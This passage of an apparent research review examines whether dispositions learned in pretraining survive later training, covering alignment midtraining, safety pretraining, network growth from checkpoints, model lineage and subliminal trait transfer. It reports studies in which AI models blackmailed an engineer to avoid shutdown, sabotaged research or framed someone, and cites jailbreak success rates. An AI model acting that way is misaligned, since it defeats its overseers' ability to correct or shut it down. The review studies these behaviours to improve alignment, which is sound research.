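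Two results in the table fit poorly with the layering argument. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs throughout its training was at 21% after post-training, well below the ordinary model's 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, and cite a similar finding from earlier work on toxic text. That may be right, but their post-training barely targeted this kind of behaviour. The same model had also become markedly less misaligned early in midtraining, although the share of bad documents hadn't changed, and they have no clear explanation for this. They trained each model only once, and their error bars cover only changes in the prompt's wording, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

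The results on timing also fit poorly with the idea that the earliest lessons are the deepest, because models that saw documents about AI behavior throughout training should then have changed the most. Documents about well-behaved AIs that appeared only in midtraining, the last 9% of base training, gave about four fifths of the benefit of including them throughout, measured after post-training. Adding them in a short extra run after midtraining gave all of the benefit, with about an eleventh as many synthetic tokens. Documents about badly behaved AIs did lasting harm only when they came late.

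Some weak evidence points the other way. Giving a model the good documents last had a larger effect at first, but more of that effect wore off during post-training. With the "You are an AI assistant" prompt, that model went from 1% before post-training to 14% after it, while the model that got the documents throughout went from 9% to 12%.

### Does the effect reach beyond the test?

Picking between two written options is very different from acting as an agent, and the documents closely matched most of the questions. Other measurements by Tice and colleagues suggest the effect was fairly narrow. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on a personality test. All four models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and none of the pretraining mixtures consistently prevented this.

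OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes testing the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on documents about well-behaved AIs and another on documents about badly behaved ones, using 340 million tokens for each, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then had the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

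On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though closer together. On more realistic tests, that order did not hold. In conversation, the models trained on documents about good or bad AIs did about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The model trained on documents about bad AIs did better on one test of concern for human well-being, and the one trained on documents about good AIs was less prone to blackmail. When the models worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

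If examples of good and bad AI behaviour help equally, the model probably isn't copying the AIs it reads about. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. But the trial used only a small amount of data and added it after pretraining, so the effect could still be stronger if such data were included from the start of pretraining.

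### Putting judgements into the pretraining text

An older approach is to teach the model the difference between good and bad text while it learns the language. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues labelled the pretraining text according to human preferences and trained the model to write text that matched a given label.

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues combined several such methods. They filtered web text, rewrote unsafe documents as safer ones, added examples of refusals and moral lessons, and tagged harmful passages. Their model, SafeLM, resists jailbreaks fairly well, but much of that resistance may come from caution it learned after pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests. When they applied their own fine-tuning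 to SafeLM's base model instead, it refused 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded.

Cleaning the text may not be enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. The model was allowed to warn a user that a drug causes heart failure, but it was supposed to refuse to name a drug that would cause it. The researchers removed all text that went from a harmful effect to its cause. The model still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when its reply was started for it, and after harmless fine-tuning the rate was 43.2%. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. So a harmful disposition needn't come from harmful text, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion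 that models can build such tendencies out of general skills.

Li, Tang and colleagues instead insert a short safety verdict after every hundred words or so of pretraining text, and continue this in post-training. In the artificial world, this cut the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% without hurting accuracy on safe questions. They also pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real text annotated this way, and compared it with one trained on the verdicts only in post-training. The first model caught 91.2% of unsafe replies and the second 80.4%, though the first also raised slightly more false alarms. When the models were fine-tuned on harmful answers, the one that had learned to check in pretraining kept doing so for longer.

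This looks like evidence that earlier training has a deeper effect, but that model also had far more practice, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Its resilience also depended on the company controlling the fine-tuning, because the company had to mix in a few dozen of its own examples and make each reply begin with a safety check. Without those measures, harmful fine-tuning raised the model's rate of unsafe answers from 7% to 79.5%.

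Minder and colleagues ran a fairer test of timing. They took about a tenth of their pretraining documents, half of them harmful, and had another model insert short first-person comments judging the text by a written set of values. For one model with 3 billion weights, they spread these comments throughout 500 billion tokens of training. For a second, they used exactly the same comments, but only in midtraining. Both models received identical post-training.

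Starting early made a clear difference here. In moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted, the early model chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late model, which did no better than an ordinary model. The early model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late and ordinary models favoured learning and creativity. In a smaller pair of models with less pretraining, the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. But the late comments worked at least as well as the early ones for resisting jailbreaks.

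It isn't clear why Minder and colleagues found a large advantage for early training when Tice and colleagues found little. Perhaps Tice and colleagues' documents covered most of the test situations directly, and a model can learn specific answers late in training. Minder and colleagues' comments were about whatever the web page discussed, so applying them to a new dilemma took more generalisation. But the experiments also differ in model size, data and post-training, and each ran only once per condition.

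Teaching the values during pretraining wasn't enough for the assistant to adopt them fully. The large improvement on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations expressed the same values in the same manner. With ordinary conversations, most of the improvement was missing. This looks more like a persona that post-training has to select than an earlier layer showing through a later one.

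Once selected, the early values were fairly durable. Minder and colleagues suppressed the direction in the activations that controls refusal, which made all their models easy to jailbreak, but the early models kept their lead on values. They also kept it after further training on chemistry lessons, although every model got worse. But the chemistry training weakened resistance to jailbreaks however early a model had learned its values. On one set of direct harmful requests, successful attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding one safety example from the original post-training for every 20 chemistry examples prevented this. So values and refusals may need different explanations, and evidence that one is shallow doesn't show that the other is.

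Minder and colleagues tested only small models and one kind of supervised fine-tuning, which is too little to support their conclusion that post-training can't install values a model didn't learn in pretraining. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits improved results on dozens of tests. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

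### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic has used related methods on its own products. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid shutdown. They concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, and that when the models had to act through tools, they fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

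This is a modest version of the layering argument, in which pretrained dispositions affect behavior in situations that later training didn't cover. That is easier to believe than that they return after later training has targeted them directly.

Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples (some 30 million tokens) in which an AI declined a tempting chance to misbehave in situations like those in the tests. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such examples.

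Just 3 million tokens of quite different data worked as well. In these conversations the user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives careful advice. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit than the models trained on cases like the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

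Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though neither was about blackmail. Tice and colleagues had found that fiction was much less effective than documents about the test situations, but they suspected their models were too small to apply lessons from gentle stories to high-stakes choices.

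These gains lasted through reinforcement learning, though that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed the model in the same direction. They are also limited evidence about pretraining, because the base model had already finished pretraining when it was trained on the documents and stories, and the advice conversations came later still, as ordinary fine-tuning. Since none of these lessons came at the start, the gains were mainly due to their content.

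### When later training disagrees

Training before post-training can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well such lessons hold up. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading jobs to crews, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where both approaches gave the same answer. When the two approaches later gave different answers, the model followed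 the charter 90% of the time.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, 2% of the set, changed so that the cheapest crew won contrary to the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse experiment also worked, but the effect was smaller. A model that had read about profit-seeking clerks went from choosing the cheapest crew 92% of the time to 46%.

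Even without any conflict, the documents only partly made up for missing examples. In another experiment, fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter, compared with 19% if it hadn't.

The charter was added late and made up a small part of pretraining, so values learned throughout pretraining might be harder to override. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that what a model learns first generally prevails, since a small amount of later training overrode the charter when that training bore directly on the choice.

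The change was also hard to detect in ordinary conversation. The model that had switched to the cheapest crews could still state the charter's rules, and it endorsed them about as often as the model that followed them.

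## How is a new model built from an old checkpoint?

A developer can start training a new model from a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier model's weights. Researchers call this a warm start. The layering argument therefore also applies across generations of models. Whether the new training only adds to what the earlier model learned depends on how developers reuse the old weights and how further training changes them.

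The simplest method is continued pretraining, which trains the same network on more text. The network's size stays fixed, which limits how much more it can learn. The other methods enlarge the network before training it further, and developers have used them to build several released models.

### Wider and deeper networks

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, showed how to enlarge a network without changing anything it computes. Researchers call this function-preserving growth.

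A simple network might have two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. Say the inputs are 1 and 2, and the first unit's value is 3. If the second unit's incoming weights are 2 and 1, its value is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. If the units' outgoing weights are 5 and 6, the output is 5 × 3 + 6 × 4 = 39.

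To widen the network, copy the second unit along with its incoming weights, so that the copy's value is also 4. Then halve the outgoing weight, giving 3 to the original and 3 to the copy. The output is 5 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 4, which is still 39. The same holds for any input, because the copy always has the same value as the original:

$$y = e\,h_1 + f\,h_2 = e\,h_1 + \tfrac{f}{2}\,h_2 + \tfrac{f}{2}\,h_3 \quad\text{when } h_3 = h_2$$

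However, training can't make use of an exact copy, because the original and the copy receive the same updates. Suppose the loss rises by 2 for every 1 that the output rises. In both units, the slope for the outgoing weight is 2 times the unit's value of 4, or 8. The slope for an incoming weight is 2 times the outgoing weight times the input, which is 6 for the first input and 12 for the second. With a step size of 0.01, both outgoing weights fall from 3 to 2.92, and both pairs of incoming weights fall from 2 and 1 to 1.94 and 0.88. The two units stay identical after this and every later step, so the wider network can never compute anything that the old one couldn't.

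Chen and colleagues break this symmetry by adding a little random noise to the copies. The units then get slightly different gradients, so they can learn different things. Because of the noise, the new network only approximately matches the old one at first. Noise isn't necessary if the training uses dropout, which randomly switches units off, because the original and the copy then get different updates.

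Deepening a network means inserting a new layer that initially passes its input on unchanged. This works with the units described above because they replace negative values with zero, and doing so a second time has no effect. Some other kinds of unit would distort the values. The new layer needs no added noise, and training can then change it like any other.

In tests on image recognition, a widened network reached its final accuracy after about 3 million training steps. The same network took about 5 million steps when it started from random weights, and ended up equally accurate.

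A common way to deepen a language model is to copy whole trained network layers. This generally changes the model's output, because the network now applies the same transformation twice. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of arranging the copies. If the old model's layers are 1, 2 and 3, stacking gives 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, while copying in place gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Copying in place worked better once the old model had trained on more than about 20 tokens per active weight.

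Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because weights in well-trained models tend to be larger in later layers, and stacking puts an early layer right after a late one. In their 20-layer model, the average weight size dropped by 0.0033 at that join, from 0.0356 to 0.0323, which is about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers. After 16,000 more training steps, the drop had shrunk to 0.0006.

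### From one network to many experts

Each network layer of a language model normally contains a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that block with several such blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have many more weights without doing much more computation per token.

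Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, turned ordinary models into mixtures of experts. They copied the old feed-forward block into every expert, kept the rest of the network, and added a router with random weights. For a token *x*, the new block's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs *f*ᵢ(*x*), each multiplied by a gate weight *g*ᵢ from the router. At the start every expert computes the same function *f* as the old block, so

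$$\sum_i g_i f_i(x) = f(x)\sum_i g_i$$

If the gate weights sum to 1, the output is exactly *f*(*x*), the same as the old block's. In one of the paper's examples, the router picks three experts with gate weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the output would be 0.6 times the old block's. Dividing each weight by 0.6 fixes this. Every token also has to reach at least one expert, which some routing methods don't guarantee.

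Komatsuzaki and colleagues made this correction in their image models but not in their language models, because it slightly lowered those models' scores after further training, from 79.3 to 78.8. The language models therefore started with a drop in quality and then recovered.

Unlike copied hidden units, the copied experts can become different without added noise, because the router sends them different tokens and they therefore get different gradients. In these experiments, small amounts of noise had little or no effect, and large amounts did harm. It is less clear how much the experts diverge, and Sadhukhan, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *STAPLE* that they can remain functionally similar.

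Wang and colleagues doubled the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model, copying the router's weights too. This brought back the original symmetry problem, because an expert and its exact copy would receive the same gradients. Adding noise to the copied weights, with about 1% of the spread of the original weights, raised accuracy by roughly 1% compared with exact copies.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues' results for T5 Base, a small language model, show why upcycling is attractive. The original model had 248 million weights, and the mixtures of experts had 2 billion. The original scored 77.2 on a set of language-understanding tests. The table shows scores after more training, with the extra training time given as a share of the original model's training time.

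| Extra training | Original network, trained further | Upcycled network | Mixture of experts from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 60% | 77.1 | 79.2 | 74.5 |
| About 90–100% | 77.4 | 79.7 | 76.8 |

This model had already levelled off, so continued pretraining barely helped, but adding capacity let it improve again. Starting from the checkpoint gives only a temporary advantage over starting from random weights. On the pretraining task, the mixture of experts trained from scratch caught up after using about 120% of the original model's computation.

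Upcycling also ties the new model to old design decisions. *OLMoE* (2024), by Muennighoff and colleagues, tested upcycling on a model with about a billion weights that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. They decided against using it for their main model. A developer can add some missing components later but can't change how the original network was initialized. Its weights may also fit the old design too closely for further training to explore much.

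### When does growth pay?

Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, studied this for widened language models with 14 million to 1.2 billion weights. Their method doesn't try to preserve the old model's output. It multiplies the old weights by 0.4, fills the new positions with zeros, and adds random noise throughout:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 0.4\,G(\theta_{\text{old}}) + \text{noise}$$

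*G* places the old grid of weights inside a larger one. The new model starts out worse than one made by careful copying, but its loss soon falls below the old model's final loss. It also learns faster and ends up better than models grown with *Net2Net*, so preserving the old model's performance at the start wasn't necessary.

Mallik and colleagues found that doubling the number of weights was the most reliable choice. Larger growth factors brought smaller gains, and beyond some point training the larger model from scratch was more efficient. They suggest that the old weights then make up too little of the new network to help much, but still constrain training.

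The gains were also clearest when the new model trained on no more than about 20 tokens per weight, and they shrank with longer training. This is a serious limit, because developers now often train for much longer. Olmo 3 7B saw about 850 tokens per weight in pretraining. Mallik and colleagues' language-model tests used at most 30 tokens per weight and only fairly small models, so I wouldn't rely on their fitted curves for runs as long as Olmo's. Still, the trend suggests that a warm start mostly saves time early in training and has little effect on the model's final performance after a long run.

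Unlu (2026) ran a much smaller test in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, doubling the width of a model with 8.5 million weights. Exact copying was best after 16 training steps. After 128 steps, it was still best if the training included extra randomness. Without that randomness, it was better to put the old network in one part of the new one and leave the rest inactive at first. Both methods preserved the old model's function, so checking for preservation couldn't have shown which would do better.

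The largest gains come from Wang and colleagues, who repeatedly enlarged a mixture of experts while training it on a total of 1 trillion tokens:

| Total weights | Change | Tokens at this size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 billion | – | about 600 billion | 58.6% |
| 35 billion | Twice as many network layers | 300 billion | 62.0% |
| 70 billion | Twice as many experts | 100 billion | 64.2% |

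The grown model was 6.2 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch with the same additional computation, a relative gain of 10.6%. That comparison leaves out the computation used to train the original 17-billion-weight model, which is reasonable for a company that already has the checkpoint but not for one planning both models from the start. When all the computation is counted, the grown model's lead over a 17-billion-weight baseline was 3.0 points. This second comparison doesn't show whether a 70-billion-weight model trained from scratch would have done better.

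In smaller experiments, which are more informative about this, they grew checkpoints of a 3-billion-weight model to 6 billion weights. With a fixed amount of additional training, checkpoints that had already trained for longer generally gave better results, reaching up to 49.0% accuracy, compared with 38.8% for a model trained from scratch. When total computation was held equal, most grown models did only about as well as one trained from scratch, or slightly better. The latest checkpoint did worse because too little computation was left for training after the growth. So growth mainly lets a company reuse training it has already paid for, and it isn't clearly a cheaper way to build a large model from nothing.

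In *Reversible Foundations*, Shravan (2026) took growth further with far less hardware. Shravan started with an ordinary model with 1.78 billion weights and grew it into mixtures of experts with 5 billion, 9 billion and finally about 120 billion weights, running each stage on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The final model has 460 experts and uses about 5.9 billion weights for each token. Shravan reports training and test losses but no benchmark scores, so the work is better evidence that this kind of growth is possible than that it produces a good model.

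Shravan describes growing a model as preserving "learned interfaces", the ways the parts of a trained network have come to work together. Some mistakes in this process were hard to notice because the enlarged model's checkpoint or loss still looked plausible, so a developer who checks only those could miss damage to what the new model was supposed to inherit.

### The costs of a warm start

Starting from an old checkpoint, called a warm start, can make a network less accurate on new data even when it fits its training data perfectly. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and compared it with the same network trained on all the data from random weights. Both networks learned the training images completely, but on new images the warm-started one scored 51.7% and the other 56.2%. With a different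 training algorithm, the scores were 74.4% and 78.0%. Even a few passes through the first half of the data lowered accuracy on new images somewhat.

Ash and Adams found training settings that closed the gap, but training with them took about as long as starting from scratch. Networks that did well after a warm start also tended to end with weights only weakly correlated with their starting weights, as though the later training had erased most of what they learned in the first phase.

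They had more success with a method called shrink and perturb, which scales down the old weights and adds noise, much as Lee and colleagues did to make unlearning last. Mallik and colleagues later adapted the method for growth. Shrinking makes the network less confident while mostly keeping its ranking of the possible answers. If two answers have scores of 4 and 2, the network gives the first a probability of 88%. Halving the scores keeps that answer ahead but lowers its probability to 73%, so new data can change the network's answer more easily.

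These image networks were small, and Ash and Adams left out standard techniques such as training on altered copies of the images. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports that this technique narrowed the gap but didn't remove it. Adding shrink and perturb and a penalty on large weights narrowed it further. Ash and Adams also point out that their results concern adding more data for the same task when data is already plentiful, so they don't contradict the success of pretraining. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text too few times to learn it perfectly, so the problem may be milder for them.

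Over a long series of warm starts, a network can also lose plasticity, its capacity to learn new things, which isn't the same as forgetting old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of short tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. On early tasks the networks got up to 88% of new images right. By the 2,000th task they did no better than a linear network, one of the simplest kinds.

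In related experiments, many units became dormant, meaning they were almost never active, and the remaining units became less varied. A hidden unit like those in the widening example gets no gradient when its value is zero, so one that is zero for every input can't recover through ordinary training.

Dohare and colleagues could largely prevent the decline by penalising large weights, by using shrink and perturb, or by regularly resetting a small share of little-used units to random values. All of these remedies weaken or discard some of what the network has learned, so a developer who wants to keep training the same weights across model generations may have to give up some of that knowledge to keep the model able to learn.

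Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, found the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that represents the tokens. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which wasn't one of the eight.

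All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, but the decline began later in the larger ones. The smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights declined only after the seventh. By then it had trained on 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per weight. The earlier training helped larger models at first, and the 314-million-weight model's score on the Vietnamese test improved by more than 1.5% before worsening.

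Doubling a model's size less than doubled the delay before it started to decline. If that pattern continued, larger models would start to decline after fewer tokens per weight. The models tested are far too small to predict when a leading company's model would start to decline, and the measured changes were modest. But the decline also appeared when the mix of languages stayed the same throughout, so abrupt changes of task aren't the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues haven't found a single cause that would explain how to prevent it.

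### Does the old network survive inside the new one?

Function-preserving growth starts with all the old computations in place, but ordinary training then changes the old and new weights together. Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage because the weights can adapt to each other. They contrast it with cascade-correlation, a 1990 method that froze each existing unit and trained only the newly added ones. Cascade-correlation therefore did literally add new parts on top of unchanged old ones, but most later growth methods work differently.

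How much of the old structure lasts seems to depend on how much the network grows. Mallik and colleagues found that the larger the growth factor, the more a model resembled one trained from scratch. The copying method matters too. Networks made with *Net2Net* used fewer independent directions in their internal representations than those made by shrinking the weights and adding noise. Exact copying may therefore keep a new model closer to the old one, which isn't necessarily good for its performance.

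There is also evidence that keeping old computations helps. Sadhukhan and colleagues enlarged a model with about a billion weights by adding tables that store a separate list of learned numbers for each token. When the tables replaced part of the old feed-forward blocks, the model still did worse than ordinary continued training after 100 billion tokens. Another version kept that part and added the tables' output, which started at zero, to its output. With 12 tables, this version beat continued training by an average of 1.2 points across ten tests. The tables' contents were nearly perpendicular to the old part's average output, which suggests that they supplied different information instead of counteracting it.

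Shravan's largest model comes closer to adding new learning on top of old. To fit the model on one machine, Shravan compressed the experts' inherited weights, which number more than 100 billion, and instead of training them directly, trained 2.26 billion additional weights as low-rank adjustments to them. Periodically merging these adjustments into the inherited weights made training unstable, so Shravan trained the released model without merging. Its experts therefore consist of old weights and a separate set of learned changes, but ordinary growth doesn't require this design.

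## What does a new model inherit from its predecessors?

A new model can inherit from an older one in three ways. Its developers can copy the older model's weights, train the new model on the older one's outputs, or reuse the same data, methods and designs. A model trained "from scratch" starts from random weights, but it can still inherit through outputs or through data, methods and designs.

The layering argument depends mostly on copied weights, because weights can hold a disposition that no longer shows in the model's behavior. In Lee and colleagues' unlearning experiments, new networks trained only to imitate such a model didn't inherit what was hidden in its weights.

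### Which models share weights?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI built its model Kimi K2.5 from an earlier one, K2. It had trained K2, a mixture of experts with about a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025). To make K2.5, it started from K2's checkpoint and trained on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, roughly as many as in the original pretraining (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). K2.5 also inherits from a separate model, SigLIP, which was the starting point for the part that processes images.

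The coding company Cursor then built Composer 2 on K2.5. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning that updated all the weights. Moonshot had released K2.5 in its post-trained form, so Composer 2 may well have started from a finished assistant. If so, the model was pretrained, post-trained, pretrained further and then post-trained again, which is more complicated than adding a single thin layer to a base model.

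Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but didn't mention K2.5 at launch. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer noticed an identifier in Cursor's system that referred to Kimi. A Cursor vice president then said that about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor. Moonshot confirmed the connection in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

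A new model can inherit its predecessor's training method without its weights, even when the version number suggests otherwise. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 by going back to K2.5's weights, where Composer 2 had also started, and following the Composer 2 recipe again.

Cursor has since developed a model that does not build on Kimi. Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) relays accounts of a talk in which Cursor's chief executive described the new model, which has more than 1.5 trillion weights. Cursor and SpaceXAI pretrained it from scratch on over 100,000 processors.

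Moonshot probably trained Kimi K3 from scratch too. In its announcement, Kimi (2026) credits new architecture and "refined training and data recipes" but doesn't state whether the weights are new. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and 896 experts per block, compared with K2's 1.04 trillion and 384. Developers can enlarge a trained network, so the difference in size alone doesn't rule out copying. The changes in architecture are stronger evidence. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that three quarters of K3's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, use a different mechanism, and that each network layer can also draw directly on much earlier ones. Old weights would fit badly into that design, though Moonshot could have reused some of them.

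There is direct evidence that the image-processing part was trained afresh. *Kimi K3*, a newsletter's summary of Moonshot's technical report, says that starting from SigLIP again caused sudden spikes in the gradients, while training that part from random weights was more stable and did equally well on image tests.

### What can outsiders tell about closed models?

OpenAI doesn't publish which of its models share a base. SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o's base. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, written before GPT-5 appeared, AI Futures also thought that o1 and the o3 announced in December 2024 came from GPT-4o. But they guessed that the o3 released in April 2025 came from GPT-4.1, and that GPT-5 would come from GPT-4.5 or a new base of similar size.

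Both accounts are inferences by outsiders. AI Futures based its account on each model's knowledge cutoff and the price OpenAI charges to use it. Its guess that GPT-5 was built on GPT-4.5 looks wrong if Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 took less total training compute than GPT-4.5, since a model built on GPT-4.5 would have needed at least as much.

A different knowledge cutoff also doesn't prove that a company started from new weights. AI Futures acknowledges that OpenAI could continue pretraining an old base model on recent text, and would count the result as effectively a new base. K2.5 is a new base in that sense, although its training started from K2's weights.

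Even companies that release their models' weights often document pretraining poorly. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 open releases on 24 kinds of information about pretraining. In 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. DeepSeek's scores dropped from 6 to 3 over its later releases. Olmo 3, one of the most open models, had the same overall score as Olmo 2 but no longer met the criterion for disclosing the other models its development depended on. These scores measure documentation, so a low score doesn't mean that a company reused old weights.

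### Family trees and founder effects

There is much more public information about the models people share on Hugging Face, a website for open models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million of them using ideas from evolutionary biology. They linked each model to the one it came from and treated the short text record attached to each model as its DNA. This record lists details such as the licence, languages and intended task.

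One family, descended from an IBM language model, had 147 members over five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct descendants, and only two of those had descendants of their own.

Models in the same family had more similar records than models chosen at random. But siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If a parent's record has 100 entries and 10 change at random in each child, a child matches its parent on 90 entries and its sibling on about 81. If the same 10 changes occur in both children, each still matches the parent on 90 entries, but they match each other on all 100. Laufer and colleagues concluded that changes are fast and tend to go in the same direction. The licence differed in about 15% of parent–child pairs and the task in 23%.

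This is weak evidence about whether dispositions survive fine-tuning, because the "genes" are descriptions of the models, not their weights or behaviour. Sibling models might match just because their makers used the same software. About 30% of derived models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same data to trace how the ability to process images spread. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their traits become common in it. Cebrian found a similar pattern among models. Of 1,063 recorded fine-tunings that produced a model for images and text, 94.5% started from a model that already handled both. Only 50 of 22,928 fine-tunings of text-only models, or 0.2%, produced a model that handled images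 and text. Nearly half of the fine-tunings from one image-and-text model to another started from three parent models.

That is good evidence that early choices of parent can shape a large family. But it is less surprising for image processing than it would be for a disposition, because ordinary fine-tuning on text doesn't add the components for reading images. About 60% of image-and-text models had no recorded parent, but they didn't necessarily start from random weights. Cebrian notes that many such models reuse an existing language model, as K2.5 did.

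Fine-tuned models also tend to share behavioural weaknesses with the pretrained model they came from, as Tan, Wen and colleagues found in *One Leak Away* (2025).

### Traits hidden in a model's outputs

Training on an older model's outputs passes on whatever those outputs demonstrate. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that it can also pass on traits with no visible connection to the data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student sometimes became much more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

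Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this could work. Suppose its preference for cats is *a*, and its score for some number is *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises *a* by 1, which also raises its number score by 1. A student with the original weights is then trained only to match that number score. Both its weights get the same gradient, so each rises by 0.5, and the student's preference for cats increases even though its training included nothing about cats. In a separately trained network, the preference for cats might depend on entirely different weights, so training on the same numbers needn't affect it.

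The idea extends to larger networks if the changes are small. Let δ be the change that turned the shared starting weights into the teacher's, and let *J* be the grid of slopes showing how the outputs on the training prompts respond to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's change is

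$$\delta^{T}(\eta J^{T}J\delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore can't move away from the teacher along the direction in which the teacher changed, whatever the prompts are about. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire any particular trait.

Shared weights help a great deal but aren't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of tests on small base models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers, and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the median gain in those cases. "Different pretraining" means the same text in another order for Pythia, and different text for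 OLMo.

| Teacher and student | Pythia: students above all controls | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: students above all controls | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same starting weights, different pretraining | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Different starting weights, same pretraining | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
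| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

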